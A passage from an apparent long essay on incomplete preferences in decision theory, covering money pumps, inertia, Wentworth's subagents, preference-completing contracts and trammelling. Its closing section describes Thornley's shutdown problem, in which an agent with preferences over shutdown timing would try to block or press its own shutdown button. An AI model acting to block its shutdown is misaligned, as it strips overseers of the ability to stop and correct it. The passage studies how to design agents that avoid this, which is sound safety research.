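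With panels of 30 to 40 percent and 50 to 60 percent, for example, she would treat the $10 ticket as equal to both $4.50 and $4.60, because the first panel unanimously favors either sum over the ticket and the second unanimously favors the ticket. With panels of 30 to 50 percent and 40 to 60 percent, both panels are divided over $4.50, so she has a gap between that sum and the ticket.

Nakamura and Yanagita add two axioms to this class, Completeness and a weak form of Transitivity that prevents an uncertain option from reversing the order of two certain ones. Each axiom corresponds to a way of combining the panel rule with its mirror image, in which every panel must have at least one member in favor. Completeness amounts to accepting a comparison if either rule supports it, while weak Transitivity amounts to accepting it only if both do. An agent that satisfies both axioms averages the advantages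 that the two rules assign.

Leonetti goes further and drops Transitivity and Continuity. If an agent's preferences satisfy only Reflexivity and Independence, we can still represent them by a family of sets of utility functions. One lottery is at least as good as another if every set in the family contains a function on which the first lottery scores at least as high as the second.

### Opaque sweetening

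Unanimity gives a surprising result in a case the philosopher Caspar Hare described in 2010. The woman with a preferential gap between her cello and the boat can choose one of two tickets before someone tosses a fair coin.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First ticket | Cello | Boat |
| Second ticket | Boat and $10 | Cello and $10 |

Every utility function that respects her preferences scores each prize higher with the $10 added, so the second ticket has the higher expected score on all of them. If she has a multi-utility representation, she must therefore prefer the second ticket. But she knows in advance that if the coin lands heads, she won't prefer the boat and $10 to the cello, and if it lands tails, she won't prefer the cello and $10 to the boat.

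Francis and Gustafsson (2025) defend the second ticket in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*. They appeal to stochastic dominance, the principle that you should prefer a gamble that gives you the same chances of better results, no matter which side of the coin yields them.

One argument for allowing her to have no preference is that she may defer to her better-informed future self, who won't have one. Francis and Gustafsson reply with a different pair of tickets. Both give her the cello, but one adds $10 if the coin lands heads and the other adds $10 if it lands tails. She should be indifferent between them now, even though she knows that she won't be after the toss. They therefore ask why she may adopt her future lack of preference when she shouldn't adopt her future lack of indifference.

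Another argument is that only final results matter, so a state in which she prefers neither result should count in favor of neither ticket. Francis and Gustafsson show that this rule leads to cycles. Suppose someone rolls a die.

| | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 | 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket X | Cello and $10 | Boat | Cello |
| Ticket Y | Cello | Cello and $10 | Boat |
| Ticket Z | Boat | Cello | Cello and $10 |

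If the die shows 1 or 2, X gives her a prize she prefers to the one Y gives her. Otherwise, there is a gap between their prizes. If gaps have no effect on her preferences between tickets, she must prefer X to Y, and by the same reasoning Y to Z and Z to X. The Upfront Money Pump would then work on her, although all three tickets offer the same prizes with the same chances.

Someone could avoid the cycle by saying that she is allowed to have no preference in such cases, without saying that gaps count for nothing. Francis and Gustafsson think that the reasons people give for this permission also support the stronger rule. They also argue directly for the second ticket, using Transitivity, a version of the sure-thing principle, and the claim that chances alone should settle choices among comparable results. The case for the second ticket is also easy to see when the choice recurs. Over a hundred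 tosses, either ticket would give her about fifty cellos and fifty boats, but the second would also give her $1,000.

### Negative Dominance

In Hare's case, the woman at least prefers one ticket's prize, the cello with $10, to one of the other ticket's prizes, the plain cello. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, examines cases with no such preference. Under his principle of Negative Dominance, if you prefer one gamble to another, you must prefer at least one possible result of the first to at least one possible result of the second.

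The shopper breaks this principle. Suppose she has four apples and four oranges, which score 12 on both u₁ and u₂. She can exchange them for a coin toss that gives her seven apples and two oranges on heads, and two apples and seven oranges on tails. The heads bundle scores 16 on u₁ and 11 on u₂, and the tails bundle scores 11 on u₁ and 16 on u₂, so she has a gap between each of them and her present bundle. But the toss has an expected score of 13.5 on both functions, so she must prefer it to her present bundle.

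Lederman doubts that such a preference makes sense. The shopper will go home with one of the two bundles, and she prefers neither to what she has. The average also leaves out that she gets many apples only when she gets few oranges.

But Lederman's *Of marbles and matchsticks* shows that rejecting averages across two goods doesn't solve the problem. Mira collects marbles and matchsticks. She values each in proportion to how many she has, and she is risk-neutral. She has a preferential gap between keeping what she owns and trading two marbles for four matchsticks, and another between keeping what she owns and trading two matchsticks for four marbles.

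1. Mira is indifferent between what she has and an even chance of gaining or losing four matchsticks. The same is true of four marbles.
2. By Independence, she is also indifferent between what she has and a roll of a four-sided die that gives her one of these four results.
3. We now improve two of the results. If she loses four matchsticks, she gets four marbles, and if she loses four marbles, she gets four matchsticks. She must prefer this improved roll to what she has.
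4. In two of the four results she now gains four matchsticks, and either keeps her marbles or loses four. Since only the marbles vary, she treats this as gaining four matchsticks and losing two marbles. The other two results are likewise equivalent to gaining four marbles and losing two matchsticks.
5. By Independence, she must therefore prefer a coin toss between those two exchanges to what she has, although she prefers neither exchange.

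This argument never averages over prizes that differ in both goods. Anyone who accepts it must give up Negative Dominance, Independence or Mira's gaps. Lederman develops a consistent theory that keeps Negative Dominance and weakens Independence. That theory has no multi-utility representation of the usual kind, because every such representation satisfies Independence.

Francis and Gustafsson would give up Negative Dominance. They imagine a job that offers a choice between $160,000 with 35 days of vacation and a coin toss that yields either $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days. The toss averages $150,000 and 30 days, which is worse than the fixed offer in both respects. Someone who values money and vacation days linearly could reasonably prefer the fixed offer, even if she had a gap between it and each possible result of the toss. They think Negative Dominance gives too much weight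 to her overall ranking of the results and too little to the money and vacation that the ranking reflects.

The shopper's preference is easiest to defend if we imagine a couple who share their fruit, one with utility function u₁ and the other with u₂. Both would want the coin toss, each hoping for a different result. It is less obvious that one undecided person should reason like a couple. But the shopper does not risk ending up with something she likes less than what she has, and if she could repeat the toss many times, she could expect to gain both apples and oranges.

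### Whether this is a weaker form of coherence

Zaffalon and Miranda call preferences of this kind coherent and treat complete preferences as a special case. This use of the word seems reasonable, because the shopper's preferences contain no cycles and we can state exactly which lotteries she prefers to which. But an agent can avoid losses even if no set of utility functions fits its choices, as Cubitt and Sugden's whimsical man does.

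The representation also describes what the shopper prefers without determining what she will choose. She does not always act as if she had picked one of her completions and maximized it, though a reader of Thornley's post conjectured that agents with gaps do. Suppose she can take four apples and four oranges, seven apples and two oranges, or two apples and seven oranges. She prefers none of these bundles to another, so maximality allows her to take four of each. But no completion with linear scores would pick that bundle. If an apple is worth at least as much as an orange, seven apples and two oranges score higher, and otherwise two apples and seven oranges do.

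If she can toss a coin between the two lopsided bundles, her preferences rule out taking four of each. They also rule it out if she knows that she will face the same choice twice and cares only about her total, because taking four of each both times would give her eight apples and eight oranges, while taking each lopsided bundle once would give her nine of each. An agent that plans ahead and wastes nothing may therefore come closer to maximizing a single utility function than its preferences over single bundles suggest.

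Even then, she could take the bundle with more apples first or the one with more oranges, because the set of functions doesn't rank either above the other. Two shoppers with the same set may behave differently, for instance if only one keeps whatever she already holds unless something else scores higher on every function.

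## Keeping what one holds: inertia and utility over endowments

A set of utility functions determines which swaps a person would welcome, but not what she does when the functions rank the options differently. When Bewley dropped Completeness in 1986, he added inertia to settle this. He assumed that a status quo exists and that a person accepts an alternative only if she prefers it to the status quo.

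The man who puts the chance of rain somewhere between 30 and 60 percent values a ticket paying $10 if it rains at between $3 and $6. His preferences alone don't determine what he will do at a price of $4, but Bewley's inertia assumption does. He won't pay more than $3 for a ticket, and once he owns one, he won't sell it for less than $6. So at $4 or $5 he neither buys nor sells, whereas a man who put the chance of rain at exactly 45 percent would buy at any price below $4.50 and sell at any price above it.

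### An assumption about behavior

A person can have incomplete preferences without being inertial. A restless shopper could have the same two utility functions as an inertial one, yet accept every swap unless she prefers what she already has. A dealer could then trade her one bundle of fruit for another, and that one for a smaller version of the first. If the inertial shopper escapes this, it is because of her habit of keeping what she has as well as her preferences.

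The habit also needs a starting point. If the man holds neither the ticket nor $4 and is offered his choice of the two as a gift, inertia doesn't help us predict which he will take. Bewley had to say what counts as the status quo and why a rational person would stick to it. The published version of his paper, *Knightian decision theory. I* (2002), gives three more precise definitions of inertia and defends its rationality.

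*Choices without preferences*, an article in *Psychological Review*, treats inertia as a separate assumption. It divides the theory of rational choice into a theory of preference and a theory of "implementation", which covers how a person acts when her preferences don't settle the matter. Inertia belongs to the second theory, as one of the conservative policies that can implement incomplete preferences.

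The extra assumption of inertia is informative because it rules out some behavior. Suppose a shopper would swap her fruit for either of two baskets, but not for a coin toss between them. No inertial agent with a set of utility functions would do this, because if both baskets score higher than her fruit on every function, so does the toss. *Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning* (2020) proves that some patterns of choice with a fixed status quo are inconsistent with Bewley's model, and proposes a looser model that fits some of them.

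### Changing or incomplete preferences

People might also keep whatever they have because owning something changes what they want. Mandler (2004), in *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, compares the two explanations. Behavioral economists usually let a person's preferences vary with her endowment, or what she starts with. Mandler objects that this treats one person with different endowments as a set of distinct agents. Many claims about her preferences then can't be tested, because what she does as the owner of a cello can't contradict what she does as the owner of a boat. We also can't say whether a swap has made her better off, because she judges it by different preferences before and after.

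If her preferences are fixed but incomplete, both problems go away. Keeping either the cello or the boat is consistent with her interests. Mandler concludes that there is no reason for the habit to end. By contrast, when we can't tell whether a habit harms people, we can't predict when they will abandon it.

Fixed preferences also link what a person does with different endowments. If she would give up a cello for a piano, and a piano for a harp, she should give up a cello for a harp. The most general model in Masatlioglu and Ok's *A Canonical Model of Choice with Initial Endowments* (2013) has no such link. It allows a woman to trade her cello only for a piano but, once she owns the piano, to trade it for anything she would rank above it if she had no endowment. Masatlioglu and Ok find this implausible, since something that can overcome her attachment to the cello should be harder to give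 up than the cello was, and they rule it out with a stronger axiom.

### A committee in which everyone has a veto

The AI researcher John Wentworth used inertia to argue in *Why Subagents?* (2019) that an agent can be unexploitable without having a utility function. In his example, a committee is choosing a pizza. One member wants pepperoni, the other wants mushrooms, and neither minds the other's topping. They change their order only if nobody objects. Starting from plain cheese, they will accept either topping. Once they have one topping, they refuse to swap it for the other, but they will still accept a pizza with both.

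Nobody can lead this committee to a pizza it likes less than the one it started with, because no change it accepts makes any member worse off. It doesn't need to remember past offers or predict future ones. Yet no way of scoring pizzas fits its choices. Wentworth argues that a committee of this kind, with one utility function per member, can represent any preferences without cycles over a finite number of options. This resembles representing incomplete preferences by a set of utility functions, except that the committee also has a rule for when its members disagree.

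Wentworth's main example is a financial market. Suppose Alice's utility is u₁ = 2a + o and Bob's is u₂ = a + 2o, where a and o are the numbers of apples and oranges each person owns, and together they own 100 of each fruit. If Alice owns everything, the market will give up an orange for an apple but not an apple for an orange. If Bob owns everything, it will do the reverse. The total stock of fruit is the same in both cases, so no utility function over that total can explain both.

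Nate Soares suggests scoring who holds which fruit, instead of the totals, in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, which reconstructs a conversation between the two men. Wentworth replies that the market still doesn't behave as if it had a utility function. Suppose one trade would take a pepper from Alice and give Bob two mushrooms, and another would give Alice three peppers and take two mushrooms from Bob. Alice vetoes the first and Bob vetoes the second. If they had accepted both, Alice would have gained two peppers and Bob would have had what he started with, so she could have given him a pepper and still kept one more than she had before.

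Wentworth redescribes single agents in a similar way. A traveler may prefer New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. Treating "New York after Washington" and "New York after Philadelphia" as different places removes the apparent inconsistency, because the order of travel no longer matters. But it also leaves a new gap, because a traveler in one of these places can't move directly to the other and so never shows a preference between them.

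### Refusing a step toward something better

The pepper example has a counterpart for a single inertial agent. Suppose a shopper has both of the utility functions above and is offered trades among three bundles of fruit. She keeps the bundle she has unless an offer scores at least as high on both functions and higher on at least one.

| Bundle | Apples | Oranges | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
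| B | 3.5 | 0.5 | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| A+ | 2.2 | 2.2 | 6.6 | 6.6 |

She starts with A. A dealer offers her B, and will offer to exchange B for A+ if she takes it.

1. Moving from A to B would raise u₁ by 1.5 but lower u₂ by 1.5, so she refuses.
2. If she held B, moving to A+ would raise u₂ by 2.1 but lower u₁ by 0.9, so she would refuse that too.
3. If the dealer had offered her A+ directly in exchange for A, she would have accepted, because it raises both scores by 0.6.

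She goes home with the fruit she brought. She has lost nothing, but she could have had an extra fifth of an apple and an extra fifth of an orange for free.

Whether this counts as a money pump depends on what we compare the result with. Wentworth's committee never ends up with less than it started with, so it is safe in that sense. But if we compare the shopper's result with what she could have had, these two offers are a money pump, and staying at A is a dominated strategy, because accepting both offers leads to A+. In Petersen's terms, the shopper is not opportunistic. She is also less flexible than Cubitt and Sugden's whimsical man, who has no ranking but still never passes up a sure gain.

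As with the cello and the boat, no utility function over the goods themselves fits her choices. Her two refusals mean that B can't have a higher utility than A, or A+ a higher utility than B. So A+ can't have a higher utility than A, but she would swap A for A+ at once.

### A different utility function for every endowment

Some people will suspect that she is a utility maximizer in disguise, and that we have only failed to include her endowment in the function. We can write down such a function exactly. If she holds a bundle e, we score an offer x by the smaller of the two changes it would bring:

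V_e(x) = min[u₁(x) − u₁(e), u₂(x) − u₂(e)]

Keeping e scores 0. She accepts a single offer with a positive score and refuses one with a negative score. An offer that scores exactly 0 ties with keeping e, so we add the rule that she accepts it if either u₁ or u₂ goes up.

| What she holds | Score of A | Score of B | Score of A+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −1.5 | 0.6 |
| B | −1.5 | 0 | −0.9 |
| A+ | −0.6 | −2.1 | 0 |

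So in a sense she maximizes utility. She ranks whichever of A and B she holds above the other. The table explains why her final bundle depends on where she started, which no single row could do.

But we built the table from u₁, u₂ and the rule of inertia, so it contains no further information about her. Many other formulas would fit her responses to single offers equally well. Multiplying u₁ by ten, for example, would change three of the scores in the table but none of her decisions. The formula also ranks the offers she refuses, and her behavior gives us no evidence about that ranking. While she holds A, she can always keep it, so we never see her choose between two bundles she likes less. Bleichrodt (2006) makes the general point that if a person's reference point is always among her options, the preferences her choices reveal are necessarily incomplete.

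Some agents with a utility function for every endowment can be pumped, which is another reason to doubt that the table makes her coherent. The best-known example comes from the loss-aversion model of the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in which a loss counts for more than a gain of the same size. In a version that Masatlioglu and Ok discuss, gaining a mug adds 1 point and losing one takes away 2. Gaining t dollars adds t^0.8 points and losing them takes away 2t^0.8, so each further dollar matters less than the one before.

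A wealthy man has these preferences, judges each offer on its own, and soon gets used to whatever he owns. A dealer offers him 10,000 mugs for $42,000. He would gain 10,000 points from the mugs and lose about 9,992 from the payment, so he accepts. The dealer then offers to buy back a single mug for $2.40. The money is worth slightly more to him than the 2 points he loses with the mug, so he accepts, and he keeps accepting the same offer until all the mugs are gone. He has received $24,000 for them and is $18,000 poorer than when he started. At every step he maximized the utility function for his current endowment.

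Masatlioglu and Ok also show that this man need not be attached to what he owns. Starting with nothing, he would choose a mug and $100 over $103 and no mug, but once he had them, he would give up the mug for another $3. Sagi (2006), in *Anchored preference relations*, studies a condition meant to rule out this kind of regret, in which a person chooses something, comes to see it as his reference point, and then wishes he had chosen differently.

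Economists who index preferences to endowments therefore have to add structure to exclude cycles. Munro and Sugden, in *On the theory of reference-dependent preferences*, assume that preferences are conventional from any given reference point, then rule out cycles with a separate restriction. Apesteguia and Ballester, in *A Theory of Reference-Dependent Behavior*, likewise add structure step by step to rule out certain inconsistencies. Mandler's complaint about untestable preferences is strongest when economists add no such structure. The mug formula is specific enough to test, and the man's behavior is odd enough that we could easily find out if a real person didn't share it.

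### A total that never falls

The shopper avoids what happens to the mug collector because every row of her table is based on the same two functions. This suggests a second version of the disguise claim, in which her utility function doesn't change. Any weighted sum of u₁ and u₂ with positive weights rises whenever she accepts a trade, because neither function falls and at least one rises. A series of trades therefore can't bring her back to a bundle she has already owned, since that bundle would have to score higher than itself. This holds even if she never looks ahead and forgets every offer as soon as she has answered it.

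Wentworth calls a function of this kind a "weak utility function". Whenever the agent has a preference, the option it prefers scores higher, as in Aumann's one-way representation. The shopper accepts only trades that raise the sum, but she doesn't maximize it. If we count u₁ twice, the sum is 5a + 4o, which gives A 18 points, B 19.5 and A+ 19.8. A maximizer of that sum would accept both of the dealer's offers, but the shopper refuses the first. No other choice of weights fits her better, because no function of her fruit alone can explain both refusals.

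Masatlioglu and Ok combine a fixed sum with an endowment. They consider a finite set of options and a person whose choices are consistent as long as her endowment stays the same. They also assume that if she would choose something when it wasn't her endowment, she would choose it and nothing else when it was, and that an endowment bad enough to be irrelevant doesn't affect her choice. They prove that such a person behaves as if she had a list of criteria, u₁ to uₖ, and followed this rule when she holds x:

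Maximize u₁(y) + … + uₖ(y) among the available options y for which uᵢ(y) ≥ uᵢ(x) for every i.

With no endowment, she maximizes the sum. Unlike Bewley's rule, this one predicts what she does when she holds nothing and which offer she takes when several pass her test. Suppose the shopper holds A and can have either four apples and two oranges or 2.8 of each. Both bundles improve on A by both criteria, since the first raises u₁ by 4 and u₂ by 2, and the second raises each by 2.4. The first has the larger sum, but the second has the higher V_e, which depends only on the smaller change. We can't tell from a person's refusals of single offers which of these rules she follows.

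Masatlioglu and Ok describe their model as constrained utility maximization. This seems fair for someone who satisfies their axioms, because she has a complete ranking of bundles and her endowment limits how far she acts on it. But they derive the ranking by assuming that her choices without an endowment are perfectly consistent. Someone who avoids losses by inertia alone need not have such a ranking. If she holds nothing, she may take A+ one day and B the next.

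### When the offers are known in advance

If the shopper doesn't know that A+ will follow, refusing B is hard to fault. Someone with complete preferences could also refuse B and go home with A. For example, a shopper who maximizes 4a + 5o values A at 18, B at 16.5 and A+ at 19.8, so she refuses B if she judges that first offer by itself.

Now suppose the dealer announces both offers at the start. The shopper with complete preferences foresees that she would trade B for A+, so she accepts B. The inertial shopper also looks ahead, but she foresees that she would refuse the second trade, because she would become attached to B as soon as she owned it. Accepting the first offer would leave her with B, which she doesn't prefer to A, so she keeps A and misses A+.

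| Shopper who knows both offers | First offer (B) | Second offer (A+) | Final bundle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inertial about the fruit she holds | Refuses | Not made | A |
| Maximizes 4a + 5o | Accepts | Accepts | A+ |
| Maximizes 5a + 4o | Accepts | Accepts | A+ |
| Maximizes 7a + 5o | Accepts | Refuses | B |
| Inertial about her plan | Accepts | Accepts | A+ |

Every weighted sum with positive weights is higher for A+ than for A, so a shopper who maximizes such a sum and looks ahead will not stop at A. If she values apples highly enough, as in the fourth row, she stops at B because she likes it best.

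The last row shows that the shopper doesn't need complete preferences to do better. She can apply inertia to her plans instead of her fruit. Her initial plan is to refuse everything and keep A. She prefers A+, the result of accepting both offers, so she adopts that plan. Once she holds B, she could stop, but she doesn't prefer B to A+, so she keeps to the plan and makes the second trade. This is the Conservative Approach that Gustafsson considered as an account of resolute choice. It is stricter than Petersen's DSM, which would also let her stop at B.

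With inertia about plans, she loses some of the simplicity that made the committee attractive, since she now has to know what is coming and remember what she planned to do. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and David Lorell withdrew the claim that an inertial committee avoids dominated strategies.

Even the shopper who gets A+ still does not prefer it to B. If she had arrived at the market with B, planning to keep it, she would have refused the same second trade.

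## The case that incomplete preferences end up completed

An inertial shopper can miss a free gain that she would have got by planning. Wentworth and Lorell argue that such missed gains give an agent a reason to complete its preferences. *Why Not Subagents?* credits the idea to Nate Soares, who pointed out that traders in a market can sign contracts as well as swap goods. He argued that these contracts would give the market as a whole complete preferences.

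### A contract about pizza

In the main example, John and David have to share a pizza, and they score the toppings differently.

| Topping | David's score | John's score |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David start with a cheese pizza. Someone repeatedly offers to swap their current pizza for a randomly chosen one, and they accept only if both prefer the new one. Both like pepperoni better than mushroom. But John vetoes trading mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes trading anchovy for pepperoni. As a pair, they have a preferential gap between anchovy and mushroom and another between anchovy and pepperoni.

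John and David could sign a contract before the offers begin. John promises not to veto a change from mushroom to anchovy, and David promises not to veto a change from anchovy to pepperoni. The pair then has a complete ranking, with sausage at the top, followed by pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese.

David may lose by this, depending on which offers come up. Suppose David will get two offers, and each has a 1/2 chance of being pepperoni and a 1/6 chance of being each of mushroom, anchovy and sausage. The table shows how many times, on average, David ends up with each pizza in 36 pairs of offers.

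| | No contract | Both give up their vetoes | John gives up his, David gives up his with a chance of 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Pepperoni | 18 | 21 | 19 |
| Sausage | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| David's total score | 97 | 96 | 98 |
| John's total score | 107 | 112 | 108 |

If both give up their vetoes, David gets his anchovy less often and would do better without the contract. Wentworth and Lorell solve this with a random draw, made when John and David sign, that determines whether David's promise takes effect. If the chance that it does is one third, anchovy comes up exactly as often as without a contract. The only change is that one mushroom pizza in 36 becomes a pepperoni pizza, which both prefer.

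### Strong incompleteness

Wentworth and Lorell call preferences strongly incomplete if, for some options A, B and C, the agent prefers B to A but has no preference between A and C or between B and C. The woman with the cello has such preferences. A is her cello, B is the cello with $10, and C is the boat.

They argue that an agent like this can always improve its prospects if it has finitely many options and switches only to an option it prefers to its current one. Suppose we give it a preference for C over A with one probability, and a preference for B over C with another. Raising the first probability makes C more likely, and raising the second makes it less likely. Both effects are continuous, so some combination leaves C as likely as before and shifts some probability from A to B, which the agent prefers to A.

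If an agent's preferences are not strongly incomplete, every lack of preference works like a tie. Suppose the agent has no preference between X and Y but prefers Z to X. It must have some preference between Z and Y, since otherwise X, Z and Y would fit the definition of strong incompleteness above. It can't prefer Y to Z, because by transitivity it would then prefer Y to X, so it must prefer Z to Y. We can therefore sort its options into levels and number them, and these numbers are a utility function.

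Wentworth and Lorell conclude that strongly incomplete preferences are unstable, because an agent that has them gains by committing itself to more complete ones and keeps gaining until it maximizes a utility function. They also conclude that if a market has no single utility function, its traders have failed to sign contracts that would benefit them all, and somebody could earn a fee by arranging those contracts.

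It isn't obvious that the agent must want the improvement. In the example with two offers, the contract sometimes gives John and David anchovy instead of mushroom, and sometimes pepperoni instead of anchovy. As a pair, they never prefer the pizza they get to the one they would otherwise have had, so they gain only in their overall chances. John and David could reasonably turn the contract down under the principle that Francis and Gustafsson call Statewise Maximality. But stochastic dominance, which Francis and Gustafsson defend, requires them to prefer it. The unanimity rule does too, because both expected scores go up, so an agent with a multi-utility representation can't object on this ground.

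*Why Not Subagents?* lists several problems with its own argument. John and David ignore the future while trading, yet they sign a contract entirely for the sake of the future. Wentworth and Lorell think this combination makes sense when a designer, evolution or a training process sets the preferences beforehand. If John and David did look ahead while trading, they would value a mushroom pizza partly for what they could trade it for, such as a vegetarian's sausage pizza. That value would change as time ran out or as they learned more about the vegetarians, so their contract would have to specify a policy instead of a fixed ranking. They might also disagree about which offers are likely, and then there might be no set of probabilities that suited them both, although they could bet with each other.

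### An agent that looks ahead

Thornley replied that the argument works only against a shortsighted agent with a veto rule. An agent with gaps could instead follow the Caprice Rule. Such an agent rejects any series of trades if another available series leads to a result that scores at least as high on all its utility functions and higher on at least one, and it chooses arbitrarily among the rest. This rule includes the memory rule and adds foresight. If John and David have mushroom and know that they can trade it for anchovy and then for pepperoni, the Caprice Rule requires them to make at least the first trade. They never end up with mushroom, so there are no mushroom outcomes that a contract could replace with pepperoni.

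Wentworth objected that agents rarely know which trades they will be able to make. When someone offers John and David anchovy, they can't tell whether anyone will offer them pepperoni later. Thornley answered that they can treat the uncertain future as a lottery. Suppose they plan to take anchovy and then accept pepperoni if anyone offers it. With a 50 percent chance of that offer, the plan has an expected score of 2 for John and 2.5 for David. Keeping the mushroom scores 2 for John and 1 for David, so the rule tells them to take the anchovy. With a 30 percent chance, the plan scores only 1.6 for John, so they don't prefer that gamble to the mushroom and may turn it down.

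Thornley added a dilemma. If an agent knows that something better is available, it won't choose something worse. If it doesn't know, it may miss the better option, but it won't change its preferences because of a loss it never notices. Any pressure to fill the gaps in its preferences must then come from something else that can foresee the agent's losses, such as a designer.

Even a designer may have no reason to fill the gaps in an agent's preferences. Suppose a shortsighted agent with a gap between a cello and a boat will face one of two equally likely situations. In one, taking the boat would lead to an offer of the cello with $10, so an agent that takes the cello loses out. In the other, taking the cello would lead to an offer of the boat with $10, so an agent that takes the boat loses out. If the agent takes the cello with probability p, its chance of losing out is 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p),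 which is 0.5 for any p, so giving it a preference for either item doesn't help. The designer gains by filling the gap only if one situation is more likely than the other or would lose the agent more, and would gain more by giving the agent foresight.

This reply seems to refute the claim that avoiding dominated strategies requires a utility function, but it doesn't show that gaps in an agent's preferences will last. Thornley conceded that an agent may have no reason to protect them. An agent that prefers the cello to the boat will resist attempts to reverse that preference, because it doesn't want to end up choosing the boat. If it instead has a gap between the two, it has no such reason to resist acquiring a preference, because it doesn't now mind choosing either one. Thornley called this a serious limitation and suggested training agents to value keeping their current preferences.

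### Secrets and simplicity

A reader of *Why Not Subagents?* doubted that the members of a group would always sign the contract, because contracts cost money to draw up and the members may hide what they want. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite studied a buyer and a seller who each know only their own valuation of an item. They proved that, unless it is certain from the start which of them values the item more, no voluntary arrangement without an outside subsidy can guarantee that they trade whenever both could gain. The buyer has a reason to understate what the item is worth to her and the seller has a reason to overstate it, so some trades that would benefit both don't happen.

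John and David could have similar trouble. The randomized contract is better for both of them than no contract, however strongly they feel about anchovy, so they can see that it helps without knowing how strongly the other feels. But other contracts would also help both, and David would rather have one that yields more anchovy. He could exaggerate how much he minds losing it, and the negotiations could fail. The objection is weaker for a single mind with gaps in its preferences, like the woman with the cello, because she isn't two traders keeping secrets from each other. Comparing all her possible plans might still take her time and effort, though.

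Another reader defended the forecast by arguing that anyone who can build a capable agent with gaps and a rule such as DSM can just as easily build one with complete preferences, which is often simpler and doesn't need the rule. This is plausible, since a person with complete preferences can forget what she has turned down and still avoid paying for her own cello. Engineers who don't care about gaps therefore have a reason to leave them out. But the two agents won't always behave alike, and engineers who want the behavior that gaps make possible have a reason to accept the extra complexity. The argument also doesn't show that an agent that already has gaps will lose them.

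### What an agent may do and what it does

Wentworth also suspected that the Caprice Rule gradually fills the gaps in an agent's preferences, because each choice rules out some later ones. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* calls this worry trammelling. Over many choices, the set of options the agent may choose might shrink until the agent acts as if it had a complete ranking.

In a part of the discussion they wrote together, Petersen and Eric Chen answer with a distinction they take from Bradley. An agent's preferences may permit several options without making any of them mandatory. The agent will then pick one, but picking it doesn't make it mandatory. They imagine a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five meters away in different directions. Once the mule starts walking toward the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it may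 have picked the hay arbitrarily, and it might go to the water tomorrow.

The Single-Souring Money Pump is similar. DSM had already excluded the cello less $10 before the woman's first choice, so when she refuses to pay $10 to swap back, she is only carrying out her plan to stop at the boat. Her refusal doesn't show that she prefers the boat to the cello less $10, though someone who saw it might think so.

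Petersen concludes that no trammelling occurs when an agent knows its possible choices or has probabilities for all of them. Any later choice is then part of the original problem, and DSM restricts only which results the agent may reach. This part of the case is a conceptual argument, not a theorem, and Petersen says some readers may reject it.

### Choices the agent never considered

The argument doesn't cover an agent that is unaware of a later choice, meaning it has never considered the possibility and so assigns it no probability. Petersen proves four results about such agents (numbered 7 to 10 in the original version of the post), all for cases without chance events.

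Proposition 7 concerns unexpected new choices that add no new outcomes. Suppose the woman takes the boat, thinking her choice is final, and the dealer then lets her choose again between the boat and the cello. DSM still allows her to have either. Petersen proves that surprises of this kind never narrow her options.

An unforeseen offer can limit an agent's choices even when it has a preferential gap between the options. Suppose the woman turns down the cello for the boat, and the dealer then surprises her by offering the cello in exchange for the boat plus $10. She has a preferential gap between keeping the boat and having the cello but $10 less. But she could have had the cello without losing $10, so to avoid a loss she must keep the boat. Unlike in the money pump, she had not ruled out the cello less $10 at the start, because she had never thought of it. Petersen counts this as real trammelling.

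Under Proposition 8, an agent that has transitive preferences and follows DSM won't miss a best result that is still within reach when it discovers new choices. A later version of the post drops this from the numbered propositions, so the last two become 8 and 9. Those two use an extended rule, Global-DSM, which compares the agent's present options with one another and with what it could have had before the discovery.

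By Proposition 9, an agent that follows this rule and has transitive preferences may still choose arbitrarily among options it can't compare, as long as it has encountered nothing that it strictly prefers to any of them. If the dealer had unexpectedly offered the woman the cello and an extra $10, she could have accepted or kept the boat.

Petersen's Proposition 10 sets a minimum on how much freedom of choice an agent keeps. Suppose the agent can't compare cellos, boats and horses with one another, whatever sum of money comes with them, but always prefers more money with the same item. The cellos with their various sums then form one group, the boats a second and the horses a third. Petersen calls each group a comparability class, because the agent can compare any two options within it but can't compare them with options outside it. Surprises may permanently rule out the cello less $10, but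 they can't rule out the cello, boat or horse that comes with the most money, because the agent prefers no other option to it. Petersen proves that there are always at least as many options that can't be ruled out as there are classes, and that the agent's choice among them stays arbitrary when they are available.

This guarantee assumes that comparability is transitive, so that an agent that can compare X with Y and Y with Z can also compare X with Z. Most of the gaps discussed so far don't meet this condition. The woman can compare her cello with the cello plus $50,000, and the cello plus $50,000 with the boat, but she can't compare the cello with the boat. Comparability isn't transitive for the shopper's bundles of apples and oranges either. Proposition 10 applies only when no improvement to an option, however large, would make it comparable with an option in another class.

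### Why shutdown depends on the gap

Thornley needs stubborn gaps of that kind. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes Thornley's problem as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to cause or prevent the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent will interfere with the button whenever it has a preference between what it expects to get if the button is pressed and what it expects if it isn't. Thornley therefore proposes giving agents gaps between histories in which they shut down at different times. If trammelling turned those gaps into preferences, an agent might start trying to keep its button from being pressed, or to press it itself.

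Thornley defends his proposal by arguing that trammelling fills gaps in an agent's preferences but doesn't overturn strict ones. The proposal adds a principle, Timestep Dominance, that makes the agent strictly prefer leaving its shutdown button alone to spending resources to block it.

| | Total if it shuts down after one period | Total if it shuts down after two periods | Chance of a second period |
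|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 1 | 3 | 10% |
| Block the button | 0 | 2 | 90% |

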